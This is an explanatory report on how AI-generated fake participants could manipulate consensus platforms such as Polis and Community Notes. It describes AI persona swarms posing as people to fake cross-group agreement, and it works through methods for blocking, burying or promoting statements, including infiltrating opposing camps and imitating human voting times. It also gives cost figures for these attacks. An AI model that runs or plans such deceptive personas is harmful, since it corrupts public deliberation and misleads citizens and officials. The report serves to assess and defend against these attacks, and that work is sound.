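# Can consensus-finding deliberation platforms withstand floods of AI-generated participants?

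## How these platforms find agreement, and what AI participants change

A consensus-finding platform is a website or app that collects short statements from many people, asks them to vote on one another's statements, and uses software to find the ones that people who usually disagree can agree on. Governments and civil society organisations use such platforms for consultations too large for a meeting room. The best known is Polis, which Colin Megill launched in 2014. Taiwan used it, with the digital-democracy advocate Audrey Tang, to gather public views on how to regulate Uber (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*). Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), applies a related idea to misleading posts. Users write corrective notes, other users rate them, and X shows a note only if raters with different outlooks found it helpful. Meta uses the same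 open-source algorithm for its notes programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*).

These platforms rely on the assumption that each account represents one person. Language models make that assumption less reliable, because one operator can now run many accounts that write, vote and argue like separate people.

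### Counting votes and looking for agreement

Suppose 100 people, 70 in camp A and 30 in camp B, vote on two statements. Everyone in camp A supports the first statement and nobody in camp B does. The second statement has weaker support, but it comes from both camps.

| | Camp A (70 people) | Camp B (30 people) | Total votes | Support in the less favourable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0% |
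| Second statement | 42 | 18 | 60 | 60% |

The first statement wins a simple count, 70 to 60, but a measure of agreement across groups ranks the second higher because no one in camp B supports the first.

Aviv Ovadya introduced the term bridging-based ranking for this approach in a 2022 report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He was addressing social media feeds that rank posts by engagement, which tends to reward whatever provokes people. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, then extended the idea to consultations and face-to-face meetings. They look for "diverse approval", meaning support for an item from people who would normally disagree with whoever wrote it. An item can have diverse approval without broad support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who agree on nothing, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a view on a couple of issues.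 A bridging measure could present those issues as common ground because two people agree on them.

Polis is the main example of opinion clustering. A participant sees one statement at a time, chooses agree, disagree or pass, and may add a statement for others to vote on. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into two to five groups. The groups come from the votes, so nobody has to declare a party. Polis then highlights statements with high group-informed consensus, a measure that is high only when every group tends to agree.

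Community Notes uses a bridging method. Its software infers each rater's position on a continuous scale from their past ratings, without sorting raters into groups, and favours notes whose support goes beyond what those positions would predict. The feature began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, which simply required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) compared the bridging method with simpler baselines in a survey of Twitter users. Democrats rated the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines' notes, and Republicans about ten. Only about 10% of notes ever qualify to appear on a post, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

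### One person, many accounts

Dishonest participation is much older than language models. A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by someone else. A brigade is a group of real people, each with a genuine account, who agree beforehand how to vote. Perfect identity checks would stop sockpuppets but not brigades.

In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur described the general form of the sockpuppet problem, the Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence in a system by controlling many identities that it treats as separate people. His main result, as summarised in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), is that without a central authority that vouches for identities, no system can prevent such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. The same paper reviews two later results.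 Friedman and Resnick showed that where new pseudonyms are easy to create, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is a loss when most newcomers are honest. Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation score can be Sybil-proof if it treats all accounts symmetrically, although some scores that treat them unequally can be. Their theorem concerns reputation systems, not votes on statements, but like Douceur's result it suggests that somebody has to decide whom to trust before votes are counted.

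How many fake identities an attacker needs depends heavily on the system. In recommendation systems, for example, fakes equal to 1% of the honest users can be enough, according to *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), a survey of the field. Community Notes adapts a technique from recommendation systems for a different purpose, so it may also be vulnerable to a small share of fakes, but the 1% figure is not an estimate of how many an attacker would need there.

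X publishes both the code and the ratings for Community Notes, so anyone can work out what a vote is worth. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, explain in *The Making of Community Notes* that under those conditions "you can't just naively add up the votes". Outside researchers had already found the supermajority rule open to coordinated abuse. The team tried several kinds of algorithm, including variants of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive. They chose bridging, which looks for agreement across groups, partly for what Baxter calls its "natural manipulation resistance".

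The intuition is partly sound, but the evidence behind it was thin. According to Baxter, the team could simulate some attacks but mostly worked with data from real contributors to the pilot. Ovadya and Thorburn were more cautious. They expected adversaries to use fake accounts against bridging algorithms, and *Bridging Systems* leaves open whether the approach brings more vulnerabilities or fewer. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) have since reached a pessimistic conclusion in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

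The 100 voters make it easier to see what kind of resistance this is. Say an operator wants the first statement, camp A's favourite, to win the cross-group ranking. A thousand extra accounts that vote like camp A achieve nothing, because support in camp B stays at zero. Nineteen accounts that pass for members of camp B are enough. If they back the first statement and reject the second, the first has 19 supporters out of 49 in that camp and the second has 18. Under a simple count, an operator on the other side would have needed eleven accounts to lift the second statement past the first. So the number of fakes hardly changes. What changes is that each of them must have voted like camp B on enough other questions to be taken for a member. (On a real platform the software infers the camps from the votes, fake ones included, so a large enough flood may also redraw them.)

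Blocking agreement is easier, because the operator only has to infiltrate camp B. If thirty fake members join that camp and reject the second statement, its support there falls from 60% to 30%. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* documents an effort to block agreement, in which a group of X users worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts.

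### What language models change

A simple script can cast votes, so the main expense of running fake participants was keeping them in character. Someone had to read each new statement, decide how a particular rural conservative or urban renter would vote on it, perhaps write a comment in that person's voice, and stay consistent for weeks. A human operator can keep up only a few such characters, so a large operation needs paid staff.

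Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use Russia's Internet Research Agency to illustrate those limits. In its 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article, which appeared in *Science* and counts Audrey Tang among its 22 authors, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five capacities:

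1. They keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's responses.
4. They need minimal human oversight.
5. They can operate across platforms.

The first capacity matters most for bridging, because an account with a memory can build up a voting record that places it in the opposing camp. The second helps accounts evade detectors, which generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The third is especially useful where the platform publishes its data, as Community Notes does, because the operator can check what worked. Schroeder and colleagues think that a single adversary could run thousands of such personas and produce "synthetic consensus", which is apparent agreement across opposing groups that comes from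 coordinated accounts. Bridging systems reward this kind of apparent agreement. Their article is a policy argument, not an experiment on Polis or Community Notes, and they present the harms as dependent on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

A fake account does not need a long voting record. In the version of Birdwatch that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the software ignored raters with fewer than ten ratings, then dropped those whose early ratings matched a note's provisional status less than 66% of the time. These filters put Friedman and Resnick's distrust of newcomers into practice, and together with similar rules for note writers they removed roughly half of the remaining raters. But the median rater in the pilot had made only eight ratings, so a fake account with ten was already more active than most real ones. A note needed just five ratings to receive a status. The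 pilot had only about 7,500 raters, and the exact numbers may be different today. But an account passes this kind of filter by reading short texts and judging them as a plausible person would, which language models can do cheaply.

AI has sharply cut the cost of inventing a fake participant, but it is less clear that it has cut the cost of getting one onto a platform. It does not lower the price of a phone number, for instance, and Birdwatch's first contributors needed a verified one from a trusted American carrier, along with two-factor authentication and a year without a rule violation.

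### Where an operator can interfere, and who gets in

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) divides the work of a deliberation platform into collecting ideas, collecting people's attitudes to them, and making sense of the result. An operator can corrupt something different at each step.

Votes are the obvious target, as in the 100-voter example, but an operator can also target the submitted statements, perhaps without casting any fake votes. In a large consultation nobody can read everything, so the software chooses which statements each participant sees. An operator who submits hundreds of well-written, slightly slanted statements uses up the attention of real voters, who may then vote honestly on statements the operator wrote.

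More recently, the written summary has become a target. Revel and Pénigaud describe how Remesh, a platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, passes the most widely supported statements to a language model, which condenses them for experts and participants to review. In the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, a language model drafts group statements directly from participants' written opinions. An operator can then target the model that reads the contributions instead of the people who vote on them. Damage to the summary can also affect later contributions, because in Grossi's scheme the platform shows the result to participants and invites new ideas in response.

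How much of this an operator can attempt depends on who gets in. The convener, the organisation that sets up the consultation, has broadly three options, which differ in who does the vouching that Douceur found indispensable:

- With an **open link**, anyone who has the address can take part. Nobody vouches for anybody, and an extra participant costs little more than a fresh browser session.
- With a **checked account**, participants need something that is harder to multiply, such as the phone number that Birdwatch required. The vouching falls to a third party, in that case a phone company, whose own checks set the price of a fake.
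- With an **invited sample**, the convener draws names at random and admits only those people. Citizens' assemblies work this way, including the ones on abortion in Ireland and on climate policy in France. Ten thousand fake accounts are useless to an operator if none of them receives an invitation. If the consultation takes place online, however, the convener still has to know who, or what, is typing the answers.

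Whether a platform can withstand AI participants can be answered only for a given number of fakes, a given cost to their operator, and a given use of the platform. The number needed usually depends on the size of the camp they join rather than the total number of participants. Nineteen fakes sufficed above because camp B had only thirty members, but they would have had little effect in a camp of thirty thousand. The cost has to include entry, building a believable record, and replacing accounts that the platform catches. A defence that raises the price of an account from a few cents to fifty dollars may stop a prankster without deterring a government.

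How much error is tolerable depends on how the result is used. Revel and Pénigaud argue that such results should guide the public like a compass, and warn against treating them as binding decisions. On Community Notes, the score automatically determines whether a note appears under a post. A Polis report usually goes to officials, who can ignore a result that looks odd. Nineteen fake accounts in a camp of thirty would do serious harm if a ministry had promised to enact whatever came top, but much less if it only wanted a list of ideas to put to a proper sample.

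## Polis: what fake voters can do to a map of opinion

The 100 voters in the earlier example were already sorted into two groups. Polis has to find the groups itself, so fake accounts can distort the result either by changing the tally inside a group or by changing which groups Polis finds. The same number of accounts can do far more damage by changing the groups.

### From a table of votes to a map

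*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation, which the software repeats as new votes arrive. The calculation starts with a table that has one row per participant and one column per statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most of the table is usually empty because few people vote on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, since they would otherwise pile up in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), the current code also includes anyone who has answered every available statement, even with fewer than seven votes.

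With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. To draw a map, Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points differ most. In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation and the seven-vote rule. The main direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The other direction, which seemed to follow attitudes to regulation, captured 6%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation, so two people who appeared close together on it could still disagree on many statements.

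An algorithm called k-means then divides the participants on the map into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, and shifts the centres to reduce the squared distances between participants and their centres as far as it can. Polis tries two to five groups and uses the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group. To keep the display from flickering, Polis switches to a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row. The Uber participants fell into two groups.

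Grossi objects to each of these steps. Filling the gaps attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far away. These objections concern fairness to honest participants, but the same steps also treat every row of the table as genuine, whoever or whatever produced it.

### Blocking and promoting a statement

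Polis next calculates group-informed consensus. (Small and colleagues call it "group-aware consensus"; the name used here comes from *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023).) For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with the statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. "Votes" includes passes. The added 1 and 2 give an estimate of one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Since every estimate is below 1, a single hostile group is enough to make the product low. Small and colleagues want that effect because it protects minorities from being outvoted.

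Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, everyone votes, and 80 members of A and 75 of B agree with a statement. Its score is 81/102 × 76/102, or 0.59. An operator then adds 40 accounts that disagree. If Polis puts them in a group of their own, the product gains a third factor of 1/42 and the score falls to 0.014. If Polis absorbs them into group B, B's factor falls to 76/142 and the score to 0.425. In both cases 65% of all voters agree, so the overall approval rate can't distinguish the two outcomes.

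Promoting a statement is different because the result depends on which group the fake accounts land in. A one-sided statement supported by 90 members of A and 20 of B scores 0.18. If a hundred fake accounts agree with it and land in group B, the score rises to 0.53. If they land in a group of their own, they add another factor to the product, which cannot raise the score.

| Statement and fake accounts | Where the fakes end up | Consensus score | Plain approval |
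|---|---|---|---|
| Popular statement, no fakes | – | 0.59 | 78% |
| Popular statement, 40 fakes disagree | Own group | 0.014 | 65% |
| Popular statement, 40 fakes disagree | Group B | 0.425 | 65% |
| One-sided statement, no fakes | – | 0.18 | 55% |
| One-sided statement, 100 fakes agree | Group B | 0.53 | 70% |
| One-sided statement, 100 fakes agree | Own group | 0.18 | 70% |

Blocking a statement therefore takes fewer fake accounts than promoting one, provided the clustering isolates the fakes. If they all ended up in group B, an operator would need about 4,200 of them to do the damage that forty do in a group of their own.

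### How forty accounts get a group of their own

Whether fake accounts targeting one statement form their own group depends mostly on how they vote on the others, because a difference over one statement hardly moves anyone on a map built from a hundred. The accounts need a distinctive pattern across many statements that shows up in the two directions the map keeps. Splitting off another group must also improve the silhouette coefficient for long enough to satisfy the four-in-a-row rule.

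The fake accounts' share of participants matters too. Forty accounts make up a sixth of the participants in the example, but they would be only about 0.1% of the conversation that the German left-wing movement Aufstehen held in 2018, which drew about 33,500 people. An operator does have one advantage over a real faction, because accounts under common control can vote almost identically, and k-means separates a tight cluster of points more easily than a loose one.

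The simplest way for fake accounts to stand out is to disagree with everything, because Gelauff found that about 82% of statements draw more agreement than disagreement. But this would be nearly useless to an operator with a particular target. If forty isolated accounts reject every statement, every score shrinks by the same factor of 42 and the order of the statements stays the same. An operator would want to change that order, because readers of Polis's detailed report can sort the statements by this score.

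For that, the accounts have to be unusual in general but selective about the target. If the forty reject the popular statement and endorse the one-sided one, the popular statement drops to 0.014 while the other stays at 0.18. The one-sided statement then ranks higher, and no fake account has had to pass for a member of group B. If the operator had infiltrated group B only to promote the one-sided statement, they would have needed 139 accounts to push it past 0.59. In a ranking, blocking a statement's rivals may take fewer accounts than promoting the statement directly.

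In theory, fakes could also promote the one-sided statement by causing the real camps to be merged into one group. If the fakes differ from all the real participants more than the real participants differ among themselves, the best division into two groups may put the fakes in one and the real participants in the other. Groups A and B then count as one group, in which 110 of 200 members support the statement. If all forty fakes in the other group agree with it, the statement scores 111/202 × 41/42, or 0.54, because the disagreement between A and B no longer enters the calculation. This requires a much bigger distortion of the map than creating a third group does, and nobody seems to have tried it.

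It is hard to say how readily Polis would create a separate group for fake accounts. Gelauff had the reported number of groups for 114 conversations, 85 of which had two. Regrouping the final votes from scratch, which was possible for 112 conversations, gave the same number of groups in 70, more in 33 and fewer in 9. The differences arise because Polis starts each recalculation from the result of the previous one, so it can keep an early division that the final votes alone would not produce. Fake accounts could therefore help define the groups if they arrived early, but might be placed in existing groups if they arrived late. This is an inference from the design, because Gelauff did not study fake accounts.

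### Why a fake can outweigh a real participant

The worked example assumes that everybody votes on every statement. In real conversations, participants vote on far fewer. Gelauff searched the web for public Polis conversations, obtained usable data for 271, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear beginning and end. The medians for these were 332 participants, 128 statements, about 79 votes per statement, and a voting period of eleven days.

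The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session that lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for a second. Because a fake participant on Polis needs to be convincing for only about four minutes, the lasting identity and memory that Schroeder and colleagues ascribe to AI swarms matter less here than on Community Notes.

Gelauff distinguishes "exhaustible" conversations, in which participants tend to reach the end of a fairly short list of statements, from "open-ended" ones, which have many more statements. The median participant answered 93% of the available statements in the first kind and 15% in the second. A script can vote on every statement, and the consensus score depends on the number of votes on a statement, not the number of people in the group. Suppose that only 20 people in each group of 100 have voted on the one-sided statement,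 with the same proportions in favour, 18 in A and 4 in B. Twenty fakes in group B then raise the statement's score from 0.20 to 0.51. A similar rise took a hundred fakes when everyone had voted. A short list of statements is therefore a modest defence, because it increases the number of honest votes that an operator has to outweigh.

The seven-vote minimum was meant to keep the map readable, and it offers less protection against fake voters than it seems to. It excludes people more reliably than software, because a script can cast seven votes in seconds, while at least a quarter of participants cast six or fewer in their first session and few return to reach seven.

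Answering everything does have a drawback for an operator who wants to stay hidden. Because Polis fills gaps with averages, people with few votes land near the centre of the map. The software corrects for this by multiplying each participant's position by the square root of (all statements / statements voted on). For someone who has answered 15% of the statements the correction is about 2.6, which is too little. That person ends up at roughly 39% of the distance from the centre of someone with the same opinions and a complete record. (The estimate assumes that the answered statements are typical. Polis tends to show divisive ones early, which pushes people further out.)

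Accounts that answer everything would therefore sit further out on the map than the people they imitate. That suits an operator who wants a separate group, but it makes it harder to infiltrate group B. An account that stops after 28 votes blends in better but never reaches many of the statements it was supposed to influence.

### Deciding what other people get to vote on

Participants cannot choose their next statement. Polis draws it at random, with weights. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, the weights favour statements that help to place people on the map, that seem likely to foster consensus, or that are new. Statements that many people pass on get less exposure. Gelauff gives the formula from the source code:

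priority = [ (1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)) ]²

- S is the number of votes the statement has received so far.
- a is its smoothed share of agreements, (agrees + 1) / (S + 2).
- p is its smoothed share of passes, (passes + 1) / (S + 2).
- E, the "extremity", is its distance from the centre of the map, which is large for statements that separate the groups.

The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes, and approaches 1.

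A statement's priority depends heavily on whether its first voters agree or disagree. After ten agreements a is 11/12, and after ten disagreements it is 1/12, a ratio of 11 that becomes 121 when squared. With extremity held constant, a statement whose first ten voters all disagree therefore has 1/121 the priority of one whose first ten voters all agree. With thirty voters instead of ten, the ratio is 961.

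Ten passes lower a statement's priority even further, because they reduce both a and (1 − p) to 1/12. By the same formula, its priority is then about 14,600 times lower than it would be after ten agreements.

This gives an operator a way to bury a statement without capturing any group. The novelty bonus makes it likely that ten fake accounts will see a proposal while it is new, and they can vote it down or pass on it before many real people have seen it. Once the bonus fades, the statement has to compete with others whose weights are many times larger. Passing looks especially innocent because real people also pass on weak statements. Gelauff found that statements moderators had rejected drew more passes than others in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement.

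Two things limit the damage. If real voters like the statement and the fakes reject it, the statement may become more divisive, and its higher extremity then restores some of its priority. Any accepted statement can also still reach any participant, as the Computational Democracy Project notes in *Semi Randomly*, but a statement with a hundredth of its competitors' weight may reach very few.

The novelty bonus also helps an operator who floods a conversation with new statements, because each fake statement starts with an advantage over older honest ones. Gelauff calculates that a new statement gets about ten times the priority of an evenly divided one with twenty votes.

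None of this applied from March 2025 to July 2026, because a bug in the source code gave every statement the same chance of appearing. (Polis had worked that way by design until January 2018.) Early votes could not make a statement appear less often, and new statements got no bonus, but a flood of submissions would still have taken a share of attention in proportion to its size. The intended formula has been back in use since July 2026, although many conveners host their own copies of the software and may run other versions.

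### "Trivial to detect"

The developers have said little in public about manipulation. The Computational Democracy Project's short page *Gaming Polis* says that people could game the system in several ways, but that "many of them would be trivial to detect in the underlying data". The Project says it gives no examples because discussing them would speed up an arms race. It does not think gaming is a concern for most organisations, but large ones that do worry can contact it to discuss botnets, targeted attacks and remedies ranging from login requirements to later analysis of the data. The Project also says that "extremism isn't gaming the system", and it welcomes a large turnout from one camp because that camp's opinions may be less well known than everyone assumes.

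The point about extremists is mostly right. As in the 100-voter example, adding supporters to a group that already backs a statement barely changes the statement's cross-group score, as long as the boundaries between the groups stay about the same.

But forty real hardliners who form their own group lower the popular statement's score exactly as much as forty fakes do, from 0.59 to 0.014. The low score is correct only if the forty are real people, because then a distinct group does reject the proposal. The vote table looks the same either way, so drawing the Project's distinction requires knowing who the participants are, and Polis's identity checks are deliberately loose.

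By default, people can vote on Polis without logging in and see a login prompt only when they submit a statement, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*. Gelauff reports that Polis recognises a participant by a cookie, a small file that the site stores in the browser. Someone who clears their cookies may return as a new participant. Conveners can require a stronger login or recruit the participants themselves, as Anthropic did with about a thousand American adults for a conversation about how its models should behave.

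Moderation can keep out fake statements but not fake votes, because moderators accept or reject statements, not voters. In 59 of the 119 conversations the convener used strict moderation, under which no submitted statement appears until a moderator accepts it. The share was lower in the wider collection of conversations, at 37% of those with a known policy. Strict moderation is a real obstacle to a flood of statements, since moderators already reject about 45% of what participants submit. But they have to read the flood in order to reject it, and a language model can write statements that a moderator has no obvious reason to refuse.

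### What an analyst would find in the data

Polis exports list the time, participant number, statement and value of every vote, so an analyst can look for signs of fake voters such as identical voting records, sudden bursts, or answers at inhuman speed. Forty accounts in a conspicuous third group should not be hard to spot, so the easiest form of blocking is probably also the most visible. Real voters also have habits that a crude script would not reproduce. Gelauff found that people take about 10% longer over a statement when they disagree with the majority, and that returning voters tend to come back at a similar time of day.

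Accounts that hide inside group B are harder to detect. Language models can help them hide by keeping each account in character and varying the votes from one account to the next. The operator can also imitate human timing patterns, now that they are public.

Data from real participants also contain many patterns that look suspicious, so deleting every odd record would remove many real people. Aufstehen received 26% of its responses in the first 24 hours. At least a tenth of all participants agreed with every statement they answered in their first session, in many cases because they answered only one or two. People who clear their cookies leave duplicate records.

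Even if the analyst settles on forty suspects, removing them, rerunning the grouping and comparing it with the published report will not show whether they changed the result. Gelauff could not recover the reported groupings from the exports even with every vote in place, because each grouping depends on the whole sequence of earlier calculations and the export keeps only the final state. Random starting points do not explain the failure, since changing them left the grouping identical in 97.8% of cases.

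A difference between the report and the new run would therefore prove nothing about the suspects. It would be fairer to compare two fresh groupings, one with the suspects and one without. That could show whether a conclusion depends on them, but not how the live conversation would have gone without them. Gelauff recommends a fresh analysis after a conversation closes, for reasons unrelated to fraud.

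So "trivial to detect" is believable for clumsy operations but unproven for careful ones, and the Project itself claims only that "many" are. Its silence about methods is harder to defend, because the code is open, including the formulas above, and an attacker can work out most of this section without help. A convener with 332 participants and no data analyst would benefit more from the advice than an attacker would.

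Two of the 271 datasets in Gelauff's collection were left out of the final 119 because of "vote-integrity concerns", a small hint that the problem has come up in practice. The paper does not explain what was wrong with them. The cause could be manipulation, technical faults or something else, so the two exclusions are no basis for estimating how common manipulation is. An operation that successfully imitated group B might also have raised no concern.

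### The missing experiment

A search of research preprints found no test of fake or AI-run accounts in a Polis conversation and no report of a real incident. This is only weakly reassuring, because few people may be checking for such accounts.

Work on related systems has mostly not addressed the question. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) models a platform with authenticated voters, so Sybil attacks are impossible by assumption. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which also simulates its electorate, lists among its limitations that "Sybil resistance is assumed, not demonstrated".

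The worked example's main assumption is that Polis isolates the fake accounts. A researcher could test this without much difficulty, because Polis is open source and more than a hundred conversations with complete vote records are available. The researcher could replay one of them through the software, add forty fake accounts on the first day or the last, and count how often the fakes end up in a group of their own. The exports do not record when moderators accepted or rejected statements, so the replay would only approximate the original conversation, but the measured frequency could still replace the assumption.

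## Community Notes: an experiment in fabricating agreement

Nobody has published a test of fake voters in Polis, but researchers have tested fake raters on a copy of Community Notes that contained its real ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) examined how many coordinated accounts it would take to get a note displayed by making opposing sides appear to agree on it. For many notes, fewer than ten were enough. Stanford University and the team at X that runs Community Notes produced the paper jointly, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

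Ten accounts are a tiny fraction of the programme's raters. By December 2025, about 1.3 million accounts had rated at least one note, casting some 184 million ratings in total, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). So few accounts can matter because of how the software scores notes.

### How a note gets its score

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then models each rating as a sum:

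predicted rating = global mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint score × note's viewpoint score)

The global mean is the same for every rating. Leniency measures how readily the rater calls notes helpful. The product at the end is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The helpfulness score is the support for the note that the other terms don't explain.

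Suppose the global mean and the rater's leniency are both 0.17, the typical values in Selvam and colleagues' data, and a note has a helpfulness score of 0.40 and a viewpoint score of 0.4. For a rater with a viewpoint score of +0.5, the model predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.40 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.94. For a rater at −0.5, the last term becomes negative and the prediction drops to 0.54.

The software estimates all of these scores from the ratings alone, choosing the set that minimises the squared error between predicted and actual ratings. This technique, borrowed from recommendation systems, is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a huge table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each row and column. The resulting single viewpoint scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

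*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains that the calculation also penalises large scores, and that it penalises helpfulness scores five times as heavily as viewpoint scores. If raters' shared sympathies could account for a note's support, the software therefore tends to attribute the support to those sympathies rather than to the note's helpfulness. To appear under a post, a note needs a helpfulness score of about 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks. Of the 1.85 million notes in Selvam and colleagues' data, which ran to January 2025, 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings and 4.0% had been rated unhelpful.

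### Faking the other side

The weakness is easiest to see with a single note and raters whose viewpoint scores are already fixed. Each rater is a point on a graph, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the straight line that best fits these points is the note's viewpoint score. The line's height at viewpoint zero, minus 0.34 for the global mean and average leniency, is the note's helpfulness score.

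Suppose ten supporters at +0.5 rate the note 1 and ten opponents at −0.5 rate it 0. The line's value at position zero is then 0.5, which gives a helpfulness score of 0.16. Adding a thousand more supporters at +0.5 changes nothing, because the average rating there is already 1. But if ten fake opponents at −0.5 also rate the note 1, the average rating at −0.5 rises from 0 to 0.5, and the line's value at zero rises to 0.75.

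| Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Line crosses zero at | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rate 1 | 10 rate 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1,010 rate 1 | 10 rate 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 10 rate 1 | 10 rate 0 and 10 fakes rate 1 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The ten fakes also reduce the slope from 1 to 0.5, the edge of the permitted range, so an eleventh would bring the note inside both limits. (The example ignores the penalties, which pull scores down when a note has few ratings. A real note that started at 0.16 would need more fakes than this.)

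As in Polis, the relevant number is the size of the group the fakes join. Here, that group includes only the opponents who have rated this particular note, not the other million or so raters.

The fake accounts pass for opponents because the software judges raters only by their past ratings. It also relies on those ratings to recognise genuine disagreement, so X can't fix this as a programming error. An operator also benefits from being able to rate any note and to see the ratings, which X publishes after 48 hours.

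### Fewer than ten ratings

Selvam and colleagues first checked whether fake accounts could acquire the viewpoints an operator wanted. They added 100 simulated accounts to the real dataset, assigned them viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, and had each one rate 100 existing notes to match its viewpoint, without access to the scores X's software would give those notes. After the software recalculated everything, the accounts' viewpoints ranged from about −0.4 to +0.4, a little closer to the centre than intended but well established on both sides.

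They then calculated how many extra ratings from fake raters would lift each note less than two weeks old over the 0.40 threshold (X locks a note's status after two weeks). They did this once with the fake raters' viewpoints limited to between −0.4 and +0.4, and once with viewpoints anywhere between −1 and +1, the range that real raters cover.

| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Movable with fewer than ten ratings, fakes within ±0.4 | The same, fakes within ±1 |
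|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes fakes further out on the scale than any of the simulated accounts got. The 7.0% and 27.2% figures have better support. They are also fairly robust to an operator positioning the fakes imprecisely. When the researchers moved each fake up to 0.15 from its ideal position, 99% of notes needed at most one additional rating.

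The vulnerable notes were mostly near misses, with scores between 0.2 and 0.4. Fewer than ten fake ratings were never enough to publish a note that raters had already judged unhelpful. So a small group of fake accounts can get a borderline note published, but can't easily do the same for one that people have clearly rejected. This finding is less reassuring for new notes, because an operator can act before many honest raters have seen them.

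Laprevotte, a researcher at Harvard, ran a similar simulation on more recent data. Ten established accounts could promote 18.3% of a sample of 10,000 unpublished notes, and twenty could promote 66.5%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Selvam and colleagues' because the notes were selected differently. Laprevotte also used a reconstruction of X's core scorer that approves only about 60% of the notes the original published. Still, the simulation supports the basic finding from outside X's own team.

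Removing a published note is much easier. In Laprevotte's simulation, a single established account could push 24.4% of published notes below the threshold, and ten accounts could remove 82.9%. Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of ratings would remove many published notes, although X's full system makes this a little harder. In some cases, a note published at a score of 0.40 stays up until its score falls below 0.39.

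### When "not helpful" helps

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's helpfulness score when nearly all of the note's raters are on the same side.

Take twenty raters who all call a note helpful, ten of them at −0.4 and ten at −0.6. The best line is flat and crosses zero at 1. Now add one rater at −1 who calls the note unhelpful. That low point at the far left tilts the line upwards to the right, so it crosses zero at about 1.5. If the same rater had called the note helpful, the line would have stayed flat and the crossing point would have stayed at 1. (The penalties would shrink these numbers, but the direction is the same.)

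The software is extrapolating, since nobody on the other side has rated the note. The calculation is somewhat reasonable, because if the most extreme member of a camp dislikes a note that the moderates like, people on the other side might like it even more. The effect is rare because it requires existing raters to be tightly clustered and the new one to be further out in the same direction. It matters mainly because it shows that the software rewards a pattern of ratings that can arise without anybody from the other side approving of the note.

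### Thirty dollars a note

To find out which defences would hurt an operator most, Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of pushing one note over the threshold. Their formula has three parts:

cost = preparation + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of casting a rating)

They estimate that preparation costs almost nothing, since the data are free and the computing is trivial. An account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan, because X requires a verified phone number. A rating costs five cents, based on ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings, each from a separate account, therefore cost 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50.

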